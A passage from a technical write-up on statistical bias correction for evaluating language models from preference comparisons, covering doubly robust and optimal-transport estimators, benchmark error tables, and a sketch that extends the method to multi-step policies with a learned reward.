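where $\hat m$ is the fitted probability that the second model wins, $\hat\theta$ is its log-odds, and $Y$ is 1 if the second model won. The denominator is the slope of the logistic curve, which converts an error in probability into an error in score. Suppose the true score is 1, so the second model wins 73% of the time, but the fitted probability is 60%. The uncorrected score is 0.41. The correction adds 0.55 on average and brings it to 0.95.

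The remaining error of 0.05 arises because the score is a nonlinear function of the win probability. Exact weights remove all the bias from an estimated win rate, but they leave a bias of the order of the squared fitting error in a latent score. Roy and colleagues know the sampling probabilities because they choose which pairs to compare, but they still need fitted win probabilities that converge faster than $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ comparisons.

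They prove that, with $T$ comparisons, the learned routing policy falls short of the best policy in its class by order $1/\sqrt T$, and they prove a matching lower bound. They don't state a result for evaluating a fixed policy, but their argument seems to give an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ there too, because the average bias is less than $1/\sqrt T$ and the noise in an average of bounded corrected scores is of order $1/\sqrt T$.

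In simulations with three or five models and 1,000 comparisons, comparing evenly matched models more frequently than lopsided pairs often gave much lower regret than choosing pairs uniformly.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of correction to leaderboards in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They estimate quantities including each model's average win rate and Bradley–Terry scores, and point out that averaging a judge's predictions without a correction carries the judge's errors into the ranking.

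### When response probabilities are unavailable

Many companies offer access to a language model's text but not its probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, replace the probability ratios with weights based on similarity of meaning. They start with $n$ human-labelled responses from the old model and $N$ unlabelled ones from the new model. An automatic judge $\hat g$ predicts the label $g$ of every response, and an embedding turns each prompt and response into a point in space. The estimate is

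$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat g(\text{new}_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(g(\text{old}_i)-\hat g(\text{old}_i)\big).$$

They choose the weights by optimal transport, which moves the labelled responses onto the new ones at the lowest total transport cost. Because the weights can be chosen freely, each new response goes to its nearest labelled neighbour, and $w_i$ is the share of new responses nearest to labelled response $i$. Their implementation uses a smoothed version, which spreads each new response over several neighbours.

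Ordinary importance weights can fail without warning. Suppose the old model chooses between two options with equal probability at each of 100 tokens, and the new model picks the first option 75% of the time. The weights average 1, but the median weight is about 0.0000006. More than half of the total weight comes from a set of responses that the old model produces about once in 3.5 million attempts. In a log of a few thousand records, the correction would almost certainly be close to zero, so the doubly robust estimate would be nearly the same as the direct method's. Xiang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

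Their own guarantee assumes that the judge's error varies smoothly across the embedding space and that labelled responses exist near all the new ones. The error is then of order

$$N^{-1/2}+n^{-1/d_0}+N^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the embedding and $d_0$ the intrinsic dimension. If $d_0=20$, halving the middle term takes about a million times as many labels. A second theorem says that if the judge's largest error is $\alpha_n$, the estimate's error is at most of order $N^{-1/2}+\alpha_n$ whatever the weights. An accurate judge or accurate weights are therefore enough, but these theorems don't show that the two errors multiply, so they provide no route to a rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

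The theory allows any numerical score. In the tests on real data, the label recorded whether a response beat one from a pool of opponent models, so the estimand was a win rate. The judge combined several small language models. The average absolute errors over ten repetitions were:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers (RewardBench 2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Chatbot Arena) |
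|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Unweighted correction | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Optimal transport | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

Optimal transport had the lowest error in every column, although its errors varied much more between repetitions on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. The true probabilities were unavailable, so the first two rows used ratios estimated by a classifier, and the table doesn't show how exact weights would have performed. Optimal transport still had the lowest error, or tied for it, in three of four Chatbot Arena tests when a simple word-count embedding replaced the neural one.

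### Several steps with a learned reward

Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. For the two datasets of Li and colleagues, bias correction would need two separate parts, one for errors in the transitions and one for errors in the fitted reward. The sketch below combines known pieces and is not a published theorem.

The first part corrects FQE. Let $\hat\rho_h$ be the estimated ratio between the target policy's and the behaviour policy's visits to a state and action at step $h$, and $\hat V_{h+1}$ the fitted value of the next state. The analyst adds

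$$\sum_{h=1}^H\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\hat\rho_h(s_k,a_k)\Big(\hat r_h(s_k,a_k)+\hat V_{h+1}(s'_k)-\hat Q_h(s_k,a_k)\Big).$$

With exact ratios this removes the bias from the fitted Q-functions, but the result is the policy's value under the fitted reward.

The second part corrects that reward using comparisons set aside from the fitting. Suppose the two options in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $\hat\omega_{j1}$ and $\hat\omega_{j2}$ be the estimated ratios between the target policy's visits and that distribution, for the two options in comparison $j$. Combining Xu and colleagues' weights with Roy and colleagues' division by the slope gives

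$$\sum_{h=1}^H\frac1{K_{HF}}\sum_{j=1}^{K_{HF}}\frac{\hat\omega_{j1}-\hat\omega_{j2}}{2}\cdot\frac{Z_j-\hat g_j}{\hat g_j(1-\hat g_j)},$$

where $\hat g_j$ is the choice probability implied by the fitted reward. Ordinary pairs don't determine the zero point, so this corrects the target policy's lead over the average compared option. Estimating the absolute value would take a similar formula for choices that include the zero-reward option.

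Three sources of bias remain: the error in $\hat\rho$ times the error in the Q-functions, the error in $\hat\omega$ times the error in the reward, and the squared reward error. The reward error must therefore shrink faster than $K_{HF}^{-1/4}$. Under the rate in Li and colleagues' theorem, this requires the reward's smoothness to exceed its number of features. A reward with smoothness 4 meets this condition with two known features, but not on an eight-dimensional surface.

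If all three are negligible and the shift is the same at every step, the reward's contribution to the error is of order $\sqrt{H\chi^2/K_{HF}}$, which depends on the horizon and the number of comparisons in the same way as the lower bound for choices with a zero-reward option. With ten steps, 1,000 comparisons per step, $\chi^2=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard error would be at most about 0.16. Without the correction, the reward term in the revised bound for FQE is about 1.4.

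The ratios are probably the hardest requirement to meet, because both sets depend on how often the target policy reaches each state, which the analyst has to infer from the transition data. If the log contained complete episodes, the analyst could avoid this inference for the transitions by multiplying the action ratios along each episode, but the weights could then grow exponentially with the horizon. The same growth would occur if people compared whole trajectories and the analyst weighted each trajectory as a single response.
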